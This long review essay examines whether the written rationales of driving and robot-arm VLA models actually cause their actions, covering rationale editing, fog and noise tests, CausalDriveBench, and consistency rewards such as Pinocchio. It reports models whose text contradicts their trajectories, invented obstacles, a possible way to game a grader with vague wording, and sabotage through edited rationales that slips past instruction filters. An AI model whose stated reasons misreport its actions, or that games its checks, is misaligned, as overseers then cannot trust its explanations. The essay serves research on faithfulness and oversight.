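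*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports giving driving models different rationales for the same scene, including emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration. The models produced nearly identical trajectories as long as they had either camera images or a record of the car's recent motion, and the paper describes the text as decorative.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that improving Alpamayo 1.5's rationales made it drive better. The method steers the model towards more accurate rationales as it generates them and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It was tested in closed loop on 888 drives reconstructed from real recordings. A language model rated 75.9% of the original rationales correct, compared with 90.0% of the steered ones. On the 300 drives that had gone worst without steering, the number with a collision fell from 46 to 32.

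In one scene, the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow, but the model had cited the green light for traffic going straight. With a corrected rationale, the car planned to stop. On the difficult drives, the number of braking statements rose 2.2-fold, and the total slowing that followed them rose 2.9-fold.

This is strong evidence that the text matters in realistic scenes, but it doesn't contradict KAIST's result. A correct rationale agrees with the images, so both lead the action expert towards the same trajectory, whereas KAIST's edits made the text conflict with the images. However, over all 888 drives, the fall in collisions was too small to rule out chance. A simpler method, picking the best of four complete rationales, raised the share of correct rationales to 85.9% but didn't reduce collisions on the difficult drives.

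One experiment could decide between the two descriptions. Alpamayo 1.5 would drive in closed loop through reconstructed real scenes and matching scenes in CARLA. In both, the experimenters would insert the same texts, including the model's own, a paraphrase, a false obstacle and a false all-clear, and record whether the car sped up or slowed down. For comparison, they would add a visible pedestrian to the images while keeping the text fixed. If the false obstacle slowed the car about half as much as the visible pedestrian did, even with the familiar images of the reconstructed scenes, "strongly causal" would be a fair description. If it slowed the car only in CARLA, Uber's result would mainly reflect the model's trouble with the simulator's images.

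### Edits and early answers in robot arms

Results for robot arms also depend on the task. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* tested DeepThinkVLA with correct instructions but changed the object names in its rationale, for example from "stove" to "cream cheese box". In a set of tasks where the same scene allows ten different goals, the success rate fell from 97.3% to 76.5%. It fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in three other sets, where the robot can infer more of the task from the image and so relies less on the text.

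Karnik and colleagues tested the same policy on a broader mix of tasks and found no drop in success in 100 simulated attempts. The policy succeeded 86% of the time with its own text and 87 to 91% of the time with reversed claims, gibberish or no text. With so few attempts, they can't rule out a true change of up to about 10 points. The edits changed the gripper's commands in 19 to 27% of cases, but as with ORION, the effect didn't follow the text's meaning. Reversing "grasp" to "release" changed the commands no more than gibberish did.

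They also checked the policy's own statements about grasping and releasing. In the ten movements after such a statement, the gripper moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise hardly moved. Some of these statements may describe a grasp still several seconds away, which would explain many of the cases where the gripper hardly moved, but not those where it moved the opposite way. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, turned off the policy's text and found no detectable change in how well it handled noisy images.

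Instead of changing the text, an experimenter can cut it short. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, adapted this test, which Lanham and colleagues had used on language models, to the ECoT robot policy. They made the policy act after only the first i fields of its rationale and compared that action, Aᵢ, with the action A that it chose after the full rationale:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the components of the two actions. If the score is near zero after the plan, for example, the later fields about movements and objects made almost no difference to the action. A high score means the rest of the text still affected the action.

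Duan and colleagues tested whether Fast ECoT, their faster version of ECoT, remained faithful. It generates all the fields at once, each based on the text from the previous time step, which cut the time per action from 5.0 to 2.2 seconds in simulation. A second version, which acts without waiting for the text to finish, cut it to 0.7 seconds. Over 1,000 simulated steps, the first version scored about the same as the original on faithfulness for most fields. The second generally scored lower, probably because its text was more out of date.

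The score was surprisingly low when the policy had generated no reasoning, even though we would expect its action to differ most from the final action at that point. Duan and colleagues suggest that the policy, which was developed from OpenVLA, retained some of that model's ability to act without generating text. If so, the complete rationale often changed the action very little.

The score also ignores the direction in which the action changes, and it has no paraphrase control. A policy might change its action because an incomplete rationale is unlike anything in its training, and it would then get a high score for faithfulness. Even if Fast ECoT's actions do depend on the text, the policy generates each action alongside the new text, using the old text as input, so the rationale shown with a movement isn't quite the one that influenced it.

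### The decoupling hypothesis

Song and colleagues proposed a general explanation for why some driving models ignore their own written reasoning. According to their Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, current training methods teach a model to plan from its speed, past positions and navigation goal, and the written reasoning is a by-product. Consistent with this, their own fine-tuned models planned equally well without reasoning or camera images.

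To see how far the models relied on the motion data, the researchers added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's forward speed. The end of the three-second trajectory moved by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false sideways motion would have carried the car. They also mirrored the car's past path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for the original direction while the trajectory turned the other way.

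Reinforcement learning didn't help. The model scored 92.56 before it and 92.25 after. But the rewards covered only trajectory accuracy and output format, and a model could earn them without using its text, so we can't tell from this what a reward for reasoning-action consistency would have done.

The researchers also measured attention in the network's final layer while it generated the trajectory. About 27% went to the motion data and navigation goal, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because 19% is a substantial share and, as with ARC, attention is only indirect evidence.

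Manalu and colleagues objected that comparing models with different training can't show whether a given model uses its reasoning. The current version of the paper partly addresses this objection with the test that replaced the decision. That test had no paraphrase control, but it hardly needed one because the replacement had almost no effect.

How widely the hypothesis applies is less clear. Song and colleagues fine-tuned only models of about 7 billion parameters, in a set-up that made the shortcut easy to learn, though they found the same weakness in OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which hadn't been through their training. But Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its text in both the Uber and KAIST studies, so training a model to reason and drive doesn't inevitably cause decoupling. The hypothesis is better read as describing what happens when nothing in training requires the model to use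 its text.

### Text that steers can also mislead

A policy that acts on its rationale also acts on the mistakes in it, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. Alpamayo 1.5's text influences its driving, so the text helps explain the driving, but a false "road is clear" could also make it hit a pedestrian. ORION was safe from a false decision in its text, but a passenger who read the text would learn little about why it braked.

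Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes produces false text without an attacker, describing objects that aren't there. On the suburban road, invented speed bumps and animals apparently kept it from finishing. An invented obstacle usually just makes a car slow or stop, but a rationale that leaves out a real pedestrian could be much more dangerous.

Correcting the text can also introduce errors. The steering method that Karnik and colleagues used fixed 76.1% of Alpamayo 1.5's incorrect rationales but made 5.6% of the correct ones wrong. In a model like ORION, changing the decision in the text, for better or worse, might have no effect on the driving.

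*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* found that DeepThinkVLA did better when a wrong instruction was followed by a correct rationale, and worse when a correct instruction was followed by a wrong rationale. Anyone who can edit the rationale before the model acts on it can therefore repair or sabotage the robot's behaviour. Common safeguards, such as filtering instructions or asking a person to confirm a command, wouldn't catch the sabotage because they check only the instruction.

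Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking a rationale for invented objects before it reaches the planner, or limiting how far the text can change safety-critical decisions. Such a limit could let the text increase braking but never cancel braking based on the images. The rationale would then explain the driving less completely, since the car would sometimes brake when the rationale gave reasons not to.

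## Tests that change the scene and compare words with actions

To test whether a model's original rationale was true, experimenters change what the cameras show and let the model write and plan again. Editing the rationale can't test this, because the scene stays the same. Suppose they erase a pedestrian from the images. If the model still writes "slow down for the pedestrian", the text isn't grounded in the images. If the text no longer mentions the pedestrian but the car brakes as before, the model didn't need to see the pedestrian to brake. When Manalu and colleagues erased objects this way, the new rationales no longer mentioned them, but the trajectories didn't always follow the new rationales.

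Even if the text stops mentioning the pedestrian and the car stops braking, the planner may have ignored the text, since both outputs depend on the images. In a similar example from *CausalDriveBench*, two cars are waiting at the same red light, and neither has stopped because of the other.

A common cause like this can produce a strong statistical link between the rationale and the trajectory. Suppose fog hides the car ahead in 30% of scenes. The rationale changes in 90% of those scenes and 5% of the others. The trajectory changes at the same rates but never depends on the text. The trajectory will then change in 80% of the scenes where the rationale changed and in 9% of the scenes where it didn't.

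### Fog, noise and darkness

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who both work at NVIDIA, found a link of this kind in Alpamayo-R1 in *Lost in Fog*. They degraded the camera images from 1,996 recorded driving scenes in eight ways, using four levels of random noise, two changes in brightness and two densities of fog. They then compared each new rationale and trajectory with those from the clean images.

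A rationale counted as changed if even one word differed. This test is strict, but measures of overall similarity can miss important changes. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" scored above 0.85 on a similarity scale where 1 is identical, although only the first mentions another vehicle. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that 98.9% of the changed rationales had a different action word or object, so few were paraphrases.

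When the rationale changed, the trajectory moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These figures are much larger than the distance between two typical points on the trajectories. According to the paper's formula, the measure combines the movements of all 64 planned positions:

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

If every position moved by the same distance d, D would be 8d, so the two averages correspond to about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per position. Their ratio is still 5.3, but the paper's 5-metre threshold for an unsafe change corresponds to only about 0.6 metres per position.

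The table shows how often the rationale changed and how often D exceeded 5 metres. The last column gives the average distance from the human driver's trajectory, which was 2.00 metres with clean images.

| Degradation | Rationale changed | D above 5 m | Distance from human trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 2.06 m |
| Noise, level 1 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 2.01 m |
| Too bright | 31.9% | 34.7% | 2.06 m |
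| Dense fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 2.09 m |
| Noise, level 2 | 35.0% | 48.5% | 2.07 m |
| Too dark | 39.0% | 51.7% | 2.06 m |
| Noise, level 3 | 45.4% | 61.0% | 2.16 m |
| Noise, level 4 | 52.7% | 70.6% | 2.30 m |

Across these eight conditions, the rate of changed rationales correlated at 0.99 with the average movement of the trajectory. Averaging removes most of the variation between scenes. For individual scenes the correlation was 0.53, so a change in the rationale accounted for only about 28% of the variation in how far the trajectory moved.

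A trajectory can also move without getting worse. In the dark images, more than half of the trajectories moved by over 5 metres on the combined measure, but their average distance from the human's trajectory rose by only 0.05 metres, an increase that could be due to chance.

The text and the trajectory sometimes changed independently, too. At the highest noise level, the rationale stayed exactly the same for 37% of the trajectories that moved by more than 5 metres, and changed for 27% of those that moved less. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that when the images are very poor, the language part of the model falls back on common phrases, while the action expert responds more directly to the damaged images. In one failure, the model lost track of the car ahead and wrote that nothing needed its attention, without indicating how poor the images were.

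Priyadershi and Frtunikj also acknowledge that their main result is a correlation, and that the text and the trajectory may both depend on the same internal representation of the scene. Another common cause could be the random numbers that Alpamayo uses both to choose its words and to start its action expert. They reset the random seed before each run, but they don't describe resetting it between the text and the trajectory. A longer or shorter rationale might therefore give the action expert different noise, which would change the trajectory even if the expert didn't use the text.

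The results for the mildest degradations are consistent with this. Level 1 noise hardly changed the images, but trajectories with a new rationale still moved 12.8 times as far as those without one. A real influence of the text would produce the same pattern, so distinguishing the two explanations would require fixing the expert's noise separately.

### Switching the rationale off

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also ran the model without rationales. Averaged over the clean and degraded images, its distance from the human trajectory was 2.06 metres with rationales and 2.33 metres without, which they report as an 11.8% improvement. Rationales reduced the distance in all nine conditions, and the reduction was largest for lane changes, at 0.91 metres.

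This test intervenes on the rationale, so the common-cause problem doesn't apply. But it switches the rationale off by limiting Alpamayo-R1 to one token of text instead of up to 512. The model learned to plan after a complete rationale, so a one-token fragment could make its driving worse just because the input is unfamiliar. The paper acknowledges that a fairer test would replace the rationale with meaningless text of the same length.

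Manalu and colleagues replaced the rationale with dots on the same model, but they didn't measure whether its trajectories got worse. The dots changed the trajectory much less than deleting the rationale did, so some of the 11.8% may be due to missing text rather than missing reasons.

### Checking rationales against the objects in the scene

A rationale may become more or less accurate when it changes. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, compared Alpamayo-R1's rationales with labels of the objects around the car. They ran the model three times on each of 100 recorded clips, with a different random seed each time.

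Their measure of entity fidelity is the number of objects that the rationale correctly mentions, divided by the number that it mentions or should have mentioned:

F = |mentioned ∩ present| / |mentioned ∪ relevant|

The average score was 35.3%, but a good rationale could score this low. Suppose a car is following another vehicle, with a pedestrian on the pavement and a third car in the next lane. A rationale that mentions only the vehicle ahead would score 1/3 if all three objects counted as relevant, even though that vehicle may be the only reason to slow down. NVIDIA's labelling rules call for this kind of selective rationale.

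Mayumu and colleagues judged which objects were relevant mostly by position. A pedestrian counted if they were within 30 metres in front of or behind the car and within 15 metres to either side. The paper reports 94 missed pedestrians, but many might have been on the pavement or behind the car, and a rationale that leaves them out doesn't show that the model failed to see them. The figures for what the model did mention are more encouraging. Only 8.9% of the rationales invented an object, and when they mentioned a vehicle ahead, there was one 98.1% of the time.

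The study's measure of action fidelity compares the planned movement with the stated action. If the text calls for stopping, for example, the car's speed at the end of the trajectory should be below 0.5 metres per second. The trajectory met this condition in 62.1% of cases. Some failures may be contradictions between the text and the plan, but a car braking for a distant light could still be moving at the end of the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans.

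In the test by Mayumu and colleagues, sideways movements apparently matched the text every time, including small nudges within the lane. In the test by Manalu and colleagues, the same model's trajectory ended on the stated side only about half the time. The two studies used different scoring rules, and Mayumu and colleagues give theirs only for stopping, slowing and turning, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the scoring.

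They then blurred the front camera's images, covered 10% of the picture, and sorted the results into four groups.

| Text | Trajectory | Name in the study | Share of 265 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Faithful | 83.4% |
| Same | Changed | Silent failure | 14.3% |
| Changed | Same | Reason-only shift | 1.9% |
| Same | Same | Robust | 0.4% |

The label "faithful" is too strong, because the test records only that each output changed. A planner that never used the text would still be counted as faithful whenever the blurring affected both outputs. A rationale that switched to "stop" while the car sped up would also count.

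Random variation makes the 83.4% even harder to interpret. In 88 of the 100 clips, the model's rationale changed between runs on the same clean images when only the random seed differed. Without a comparison rate for repeated runs on clean images, we can't say how many of the changes came from the blur. The silent failures are more informative because they show that the text can stay the same while the plan changes. However, random noise in the action expert could also explain some of them.

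### Separating a common cause from an influence

Mayumu and colleagues propose a mathematical condition for a perfectly faithful model:

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The condition requires that once we know the scene X, the rationale R adds no information about the trajectory T. But a planner that ignores its rationale would also meet this condition perfectly.

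A positive value would be better evidence of influence when the text varies between runs of the same scene. Alpamayo-R1 writes different rationales for the same images, so an experimenter could run one scene hundreds of times and compare the trajectories that follow "stop" with those that follow "keep speed". Because the scene would be identical in every run, any difference would have to come from the rationale, provided the action expert's noise is independent of the text.

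Another method combines a scene change with an edited rationale. Write o and z for the original images and rationale, and o′ and z′ for the new ones. If a(o, z) is a property of the planned trajectory, such as its length, its total change splits into two parts:

a(o′, z′) − a(o, z) = [a(o′, z) − a(o, z)] + [a(o′, z′) − a(o′, z)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the images while keeping the old text, and the second is the effect of then updating the text. Suppose the model plans to drive 60 metres on an empty road but 40 when a pedestrian appears. If it plans 44 metres when given the images of the pedestrian with the old text "the road is clear", the images account directly for 16 metres of the 20-metre reduction and the text for the other 4.

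Nguyen and colleagues came close to this design when they showed the model obstacles along with a false report that the road was clear. Their results suggest that much of Alpamayo 1.5's braking for pedestrians depended on the rationale, while the images were enough to make it stop for another car. A model may react oddly when its text and images disagree, but this method does address whether its driving depends on the rationale or the images, which tests that change both at once leave open.

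### Active, dormant and irrelevant causes

To judge a rationale, we also need to know which objects in the scene should affect the driving. *CausalDriveBench*, from September 2026, divides the objects in a scene into three groups. Suppose a car is driving through a junction with a green light, a pedestrian waiting by the crossing and a parked car.

| Object | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Green light | Active | The car is proceeding because of it |
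| Pedestrian | Dormant | They don't affect the car now, but would if they stepped into the road |
| Parked car | Distractor | It is visible but has no realistic way to affect the car's present movement |

An object is active if removing it from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or direction. It is dormant if one realistic movement within the next half-second could make it active. Under these definitions, a rationale for driving on could omit the waiting pedestrian without being wrong, but a score based on distance might count the omission as an error.

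The researchers, from Fastcode AI, Renesas Electronics and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to draft these labels for scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Human reviewers checked 3,189 drafts and changed 46% of them, most often because Claude had treated an irrelevant object as a cause. Two people also labelled 50 scenes independently. They agreed well on active objects and distractors but less well on dormant objects, because it is hard to tell from a few images whether a pedestrian is about to cross.

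The final benchmark has 7,285 questions. Some ask what is affecting the car now, and others ask what would happen if something in the scene were different. In an independent check of 365 answers, the reviewers disagreed with three.

The team tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models. NVIDIA's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2 did best, with 70.6% correct, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Four driving models scored below chance. One of them, Alpamayo 1.5, scored 36.9%, 33.7 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason-2, which the team treats as its base model.

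The team suspects that the reward for matching text to trajectories is responsible, because it ties the model's reasoning to ordinary driving. Another driving model, OpenREAD, received a separate reward for correct answers and lost just 2.3 points compared with its base. But only three of the tested driving models had this kind of training, they differed in many other ways, and nobody retrained one with a different reward to test the explanation.

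A low score can also reflect trouble with the question format, because any answer the scoring program couldn't recognise counted as wrong. ORION got 68.7% of the yes-or-no questions right but none of the multiple-choice questions, which the team attributes to answers that didn't fit the expected A, B, C or D format. Alpamayo normally writes a short rationale for its own next manoeuvre, so answering questions about hypothetical events is an unfamiliar task. It may answer them badly and still give a correct reason for braking.

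### Trajectories for events that never happened

*CausalDriveBench* also requires models to plan for the hypothetical events. In one example, a hypothetical pedestrian steps onto the crossing while the car is turning left at about 4 metres per second. The model has to say whether the car should react and give the car's future positions. The benchmark compares those positions with one of 1,000 reference trajectories.

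Claude Opus 4.6 generated the reference trajectories, because the events didn't happen and no human had driven through them. It chose the positions one at a time, while a program rejected any that left the lane, hit something or required too sudden a movement. Another program smoothed the result, and a final check removed 177 of 1,177 candidates. The remaining trajectories are plausible but not the only correct ones. A model could receive a large error for a safe plan if it braked earlier than Claude's trajectory or steered around an obstacle where Claude had braked.

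The table shows results for five of the models. "Actual scene" is the average distance from the human driver's trajectory over three seconds, and "hypothetical event" is the distance from the reference trajectory when the question describes a change happening now. The last column gives the share of all hypothetical cases in which the trajectory clearly changed in the right direction.

| Model | Questions correct | Error, actual scene | Error, hypothetical event | Changed in the right direction |
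|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | 1.79 m | 3.46 m | Graded differently |
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m | 0% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m | 20.1% |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m | 48.7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m | 16.8% |

WiseAD changed its trajectories correctly far more often than the other models, although it answered fewer questions correctly than random guessing would. ORION's trajectory barely changed in 98.7% of cases. Across all 13 models, the correlation between answer accuracy and trajectory error in the actual scenes was about −0.1. The team concludes that language and planning are decoupled.

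That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. With only 13 models, a correlation of −0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The models also produce trajectories in different ways, and those with a dedicated planner did much better than those that write coordinates as text. These differences could hide a link between reasoning and planning within each model. A comparison across models also can't show whether a particular car's braking depended on its rationale.

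A more basic problem with the trajectory test is that the images don't change. The question describes a pedestrian on the crossing, but the cameras still show the crossing empty. A planner that continues may have failed to interpret the question correctly, or it may be relying on its cameras, as we would normally want. The team replaced the rationales of Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD to see whether the text could affect the plan, but only in one scene.

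Some questions also require the model to plan from about a second and a half earlier, as if something had been different then. The team says this differs from the models' training and treats it as a stress test. Even for present events, the team prompts Alpamayo 1.5 to write six positions as structured text, although its action expert normally produces the positions. If the scored positions came from that text, we can learn little from the result about how Alpamayo plans when it drives.

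### Moving the object in front of a robot arm

An experimenter can make a real change to the scene while a robot arm is doing a task. In some tasks in *MotorMind* (2026), the robot is told to put a wine bottle on a rack, for example, and the bottle moves before the robot picks it up, while the instruction stays the same. Harder versions move the object two or three times, and others move the container it should go into.

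These tasks test whether the robot adapts, and the same set-up could test its explanations. A policy like ECoT would suit this well because it writes down each object's coordinates before the robot moves. After moving a mushroom, the experimenter could check whether the new coordinates were right and whether the gripper went there. Even if both were correct, the images might have guided the gripper directly. To check, the experimenter could put the old coordinates back into the text while the camera showed the mushroom in its new place. If the gripper then reached for the empty spot instead of the mushroom, it would be following the text rather than the image.

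## Training and run-time checks that make words and actions agree

If a car's rationale calls for stopping but its planned trajectory doesn't stop, developers can retrain the model with a reward for agreement between the two. They can also compare the text and trajectory while the car is driving, and reject or flag a plan that doesn't match. Both methods can make the text a better guide to what the car will do next, but they don't guarantee that it describes how the model chose the action. Few of the studies that tried these methods tested whether it does.

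### Better driving without better reasons

In July 2026, Foutter and colleagues tested whether RL post-training, which mostly rewards good driving, also improves the reasoning. They ran Alpamayo checkpoints from before and after RL on 200 recorded scenes. An annotator looked at the camera image and the two rationales, and judged whether the rationales differed in substance and whether each one fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which checkpoint's trajectory was closer to the human driver's.

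The sideways error fell most reliably where the annotator preferred the rationale from after RL. But the model also tended to drive better after RL where neither rationale fitted the scene, and even where the annotator preferred the rationale from before RL. So RL often improved the trajectory while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

The study is small, with 200 scenes split into six groups. If the checkpoints were the public Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, RL is also not the only difference between them, as Nguyen and colleagues noted. Still, the result does not support the idea that a model that drives well will automatically give good reasons.

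### Five checks along the rationale

Foutter and colleagues therefore built a driving model whose rationale has separate stages that a grader can check. The model first describes the scene (z₁), then justifies a manoeuvre (z₂), then picks a high-level action (z₃) made up of one speed decision and one steering decision. Finally it generates the trajectory (a), which has 24 positions over six seconds. In the ideal case, each stage would depend only on the one before it, starting from the observation o:

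o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

The grader checks five pairs. The examples in the last column are failures that could occur at a pedestrian crossing.

| Pair | What has to agree | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| o and z₁ | Image and scene description | The description includes a pedestrian, but the crossing is empty |
| z₁ and z₂ | Scene description and justification | The description has an empty crossing, but the justification is to let a pedestrian cross |
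| z₂ and z₃ | Justification and high-level action | The justification is to let a pedestrian cross, but the action is to keep to a target speed |
| z₃ and a | High-level action and trajectory | The action is to stop, but the car keeps moving at a steady speed |
| z₂ and a | Justification and trajectory | The justification is to let the pedestrian go first, but the car slows a little and drives through ahead of them |

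The last pair deliberately skips a stage, because a trajectory can fit a broad action such as "yield" without doing what the justification called for. Alpamayo's consistency reward checks only whether the trajectory matches the stated behaviour, so it would miss the first three kinds of failure.

### Why passing every check is not enough

Let R(u, v) be 1 if v is consistent with u and 0 if it isn't. The whole rationale passes only if every pair does:

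F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

Foutter and colleagues' definition of strict faithfulness requires that when an experimenter overwrites one stage of the text, all later stages change to match. The original image must also have no other route for restoring the old action. For example, replacing "keep to the lane" with "turn right" would have to produce a right turn.

They then argue that a strictly faithful model always has F = 1. Each stage comes from the one before it, so a perfect grader would find every neighbouring pair consistent. The justification can affect the trajectory only through the high-level action, so the justification and trajectory must also be consistent. A model that fails a check is therefore not strictly faithful.

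Passing the checks is necessary for strict faithfulness but not sufficient, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose a network decides to brake directly from the image, and separately generates a correct description of the pedestrian, a sensible justification and the action "yield". Every pair is consistent and F = 1, but the car would still brake if someone changed the text to "keep to a target speed".

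Even the proof of necessity assumes that a stage produced from the previous one also makes sense given the previous one, which may not be true of real networks. A network that always turned left after the text "turn right" would be completely controlled by its text but would still fail the fourth check. ORION came close to this when repetitions of the word "depicts" changed its speed.

The first check also measures grounding, meaning whether the text matches the image, which is different from faithfulness. If a model mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and brakes for that reason, its text is faithful to the decision but still fails the check. A passenger would want to know if the text was ungrounded or unfaithful, but a low score doesn't show which problem the model has.

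### Training a critic and using it as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, so Foutter and colleagues trained a small grader called Pinocchio. It is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that estimates the probability that a pair is consistent. Its training set had 40,000 records, 10,000 from each of four sources:

- rationales that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written for recorded human drives
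- rationales and trajectories from the driving model itself, before RL
- records in which a program had swapped one part for the same part of another record
- records in which Gemini had planted a single subtle contradiction

Gemini then labelled the pairs in all the records. To check its labels, four people labelled 100 of the records themselves. Gemini agreed with their majority 87 to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. The people often disagreed about whether a description fitted the image, so part of the remaining error arises because the question is hard. On 250 records held back from training, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent examples) ranged from 78 to 94%.

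One of the five labels doesn't match its definition. The paper labels the second score as a comparison of the scene description and the justification, but Gemini was instructed to compare the justification with the image and ignore the description. The second score therefore also measures grounding, and no check tests whether the justification follows from the description.

During RL, each attempt receives the reward

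r = −ADE + log P₁ + log P₂ + log P₃ + log P₄ + log P₅ + format

where P₁ to P₅ are Pinocchio's probabilities for the five pairs and the last term penalises output with the wrong structure. Because of the logarithms, one bad pair outweighs four good ones. If all five probabilities are 0.9, their logarithms add up to −0.53. If one of them drops to 0.01, the sum is −5.03, which costs the model as much as an extra 4.5 metres of ADE.

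### More agreement for slightly worse trajectories

Foutter and colleagues trained on about 100,000 scenes from American roads and tested on about 20,000 from German ones. They trained several models from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, each with a different reward. In the table, "similarity" is a grade from 0 to 5 for how well the output matches a reference rationale. This grade closely resembles the reasoning reward for Alpamayo-R1.

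| Reward | ADE | Passed every check | Description fits image | Trajectory fits action | Trajectory fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| ADE | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Similarity | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio and ADE | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio's advantage came from the pairs that involve the trajectory. The similarity reward produced better grounded descriptions, which fits with Pinocchio being weakest on the pairs that depend on the image. Pinocchio's driving was slightly less accurate, with ADE about 4% higher than with the ADE reward alone and 1% higher than with the similarity reward. The methods ranked in the same order on American roads, but Pinocchio's lead over the similarity reward shrank from 3.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

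A lead this small is hard to interpret because Gemini was used at every stage. It wrote the rationales used for the model's initial training, labelled the examples that trained Pinocchio, and graded the final models. The Pinocchio model was in effect trained to match Gemini's judgments, while the similarity grades came from an unmodified Qwen model. People checked some of Gemini's labels before RL, but the paper reports no human grades for the RL-trained models.

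Gemini's instructions also allow a justification that makes no specific claim about the motion to count as consistent with any trajectory. A model could therefore raise its score by writing vaguer justifications, since "proceed with care" would pass where "brake to a stop" might fail. The paper doesn't report whether that happened.

Chance is another possible explanation. The results come from one final checkpoint per reward, and *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of language models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation, found that the results of RL for faithful reasoning varied considerably between training runs. The 18-point gap between Pinocchio and the ADE reward is much less likely to be due to chance than the 4-point gap.

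### Sixty-six inserted hazards

Consistency might matter most in rare emergencies, where a model can't rely on what drivers usually do. Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add a hazard to the forward camera image in each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming car in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. Gemini compared each model's output with and without the hazard. It judged whether the text identified the hazard and called for a reaction, whether the trajectory was a sensible response, and whether the text and trajectory fitted each other and the hazard. Only a full score counted as a success. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

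| Model | Text reacted | Trajectory reacted | Both fitted the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio and ADE | 12 (18.2%) | 21 (31.8%) | 5 (7.6%) |
| Similarity | 6 (9.1%) | 14 (21.2%) | 3 (4.5%) |
| ADE | 11 (16.7%) | 16 (24.2%) | 3 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 (16.9%) | 10 (15.4%) | 3 (4.6%) |

The paper describes the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, but the difference is five scenes against three, which chance could easily produce. All four models failed in more than 90% of the scenes, although none had trained on AI-edited images.

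In one scene with an inserted cyclist, the model trained on ADE alone wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing. The Pinocchio model wrote that it should brake, and its trajectory included braking.

The first two columns show that the Pinocchio model's trajectory reacted properly in 21 scenes, but its text did so in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the model planned a sensible response to a hazard that its text had missed or described poorly. The simpler of two possible explanations is that the image influenced the trajectory directly, which strict faithfulness doesn't allow. The other is that vague wording in the text passed the information on.

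### Choosing the action that matches the plan

A developer can also leave the policy as it is and filter its actions. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated robot arm. The policy, a version of the VLA model π₀, writes out a plan, the steps it has finished, and the next step. For familiar tasks, the written plan was always correct, and most failures came from the movements. For example, the policy might write "pick up the soup" while the gripper closes on the cream cheese.

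Their method has three steps:

1. The policy generates ten different action sequences for the same written step.
2. Ten copies of the simulator play the sequences out.
3. GPT-4o compares images from before and after each sequence with the written step, and answers whether the robot achieved it. The robot uses the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

The table shows success rates for policies trained on the largest of three datasets, with 50 attempts at each task.

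| Test | No text | Text | Text and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in other words | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned skills | 16% | 38% | 53% |

The check can only choose among the sequences the policy generates. When Wu and colleagues trained the policy on their smallest dataset, it succeeded at new combinations 18% of the time without the check and 16% with it. The policy had been trained on too little data to generate a good sequence even once in ten tries.

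The results also depend heavily on simulation. The predictor was an exact copy of the test environment, so its predictions were essentially perfect. Once GPT-4o had accepted a sequence, the researchers set every copy of the simulator to the state that the sequence had reached. The robot could therefore try each step ten times, keep a successful try and undo the rest. A real robot could not reset its surroundings this way after, for example, knocking over a bottle.

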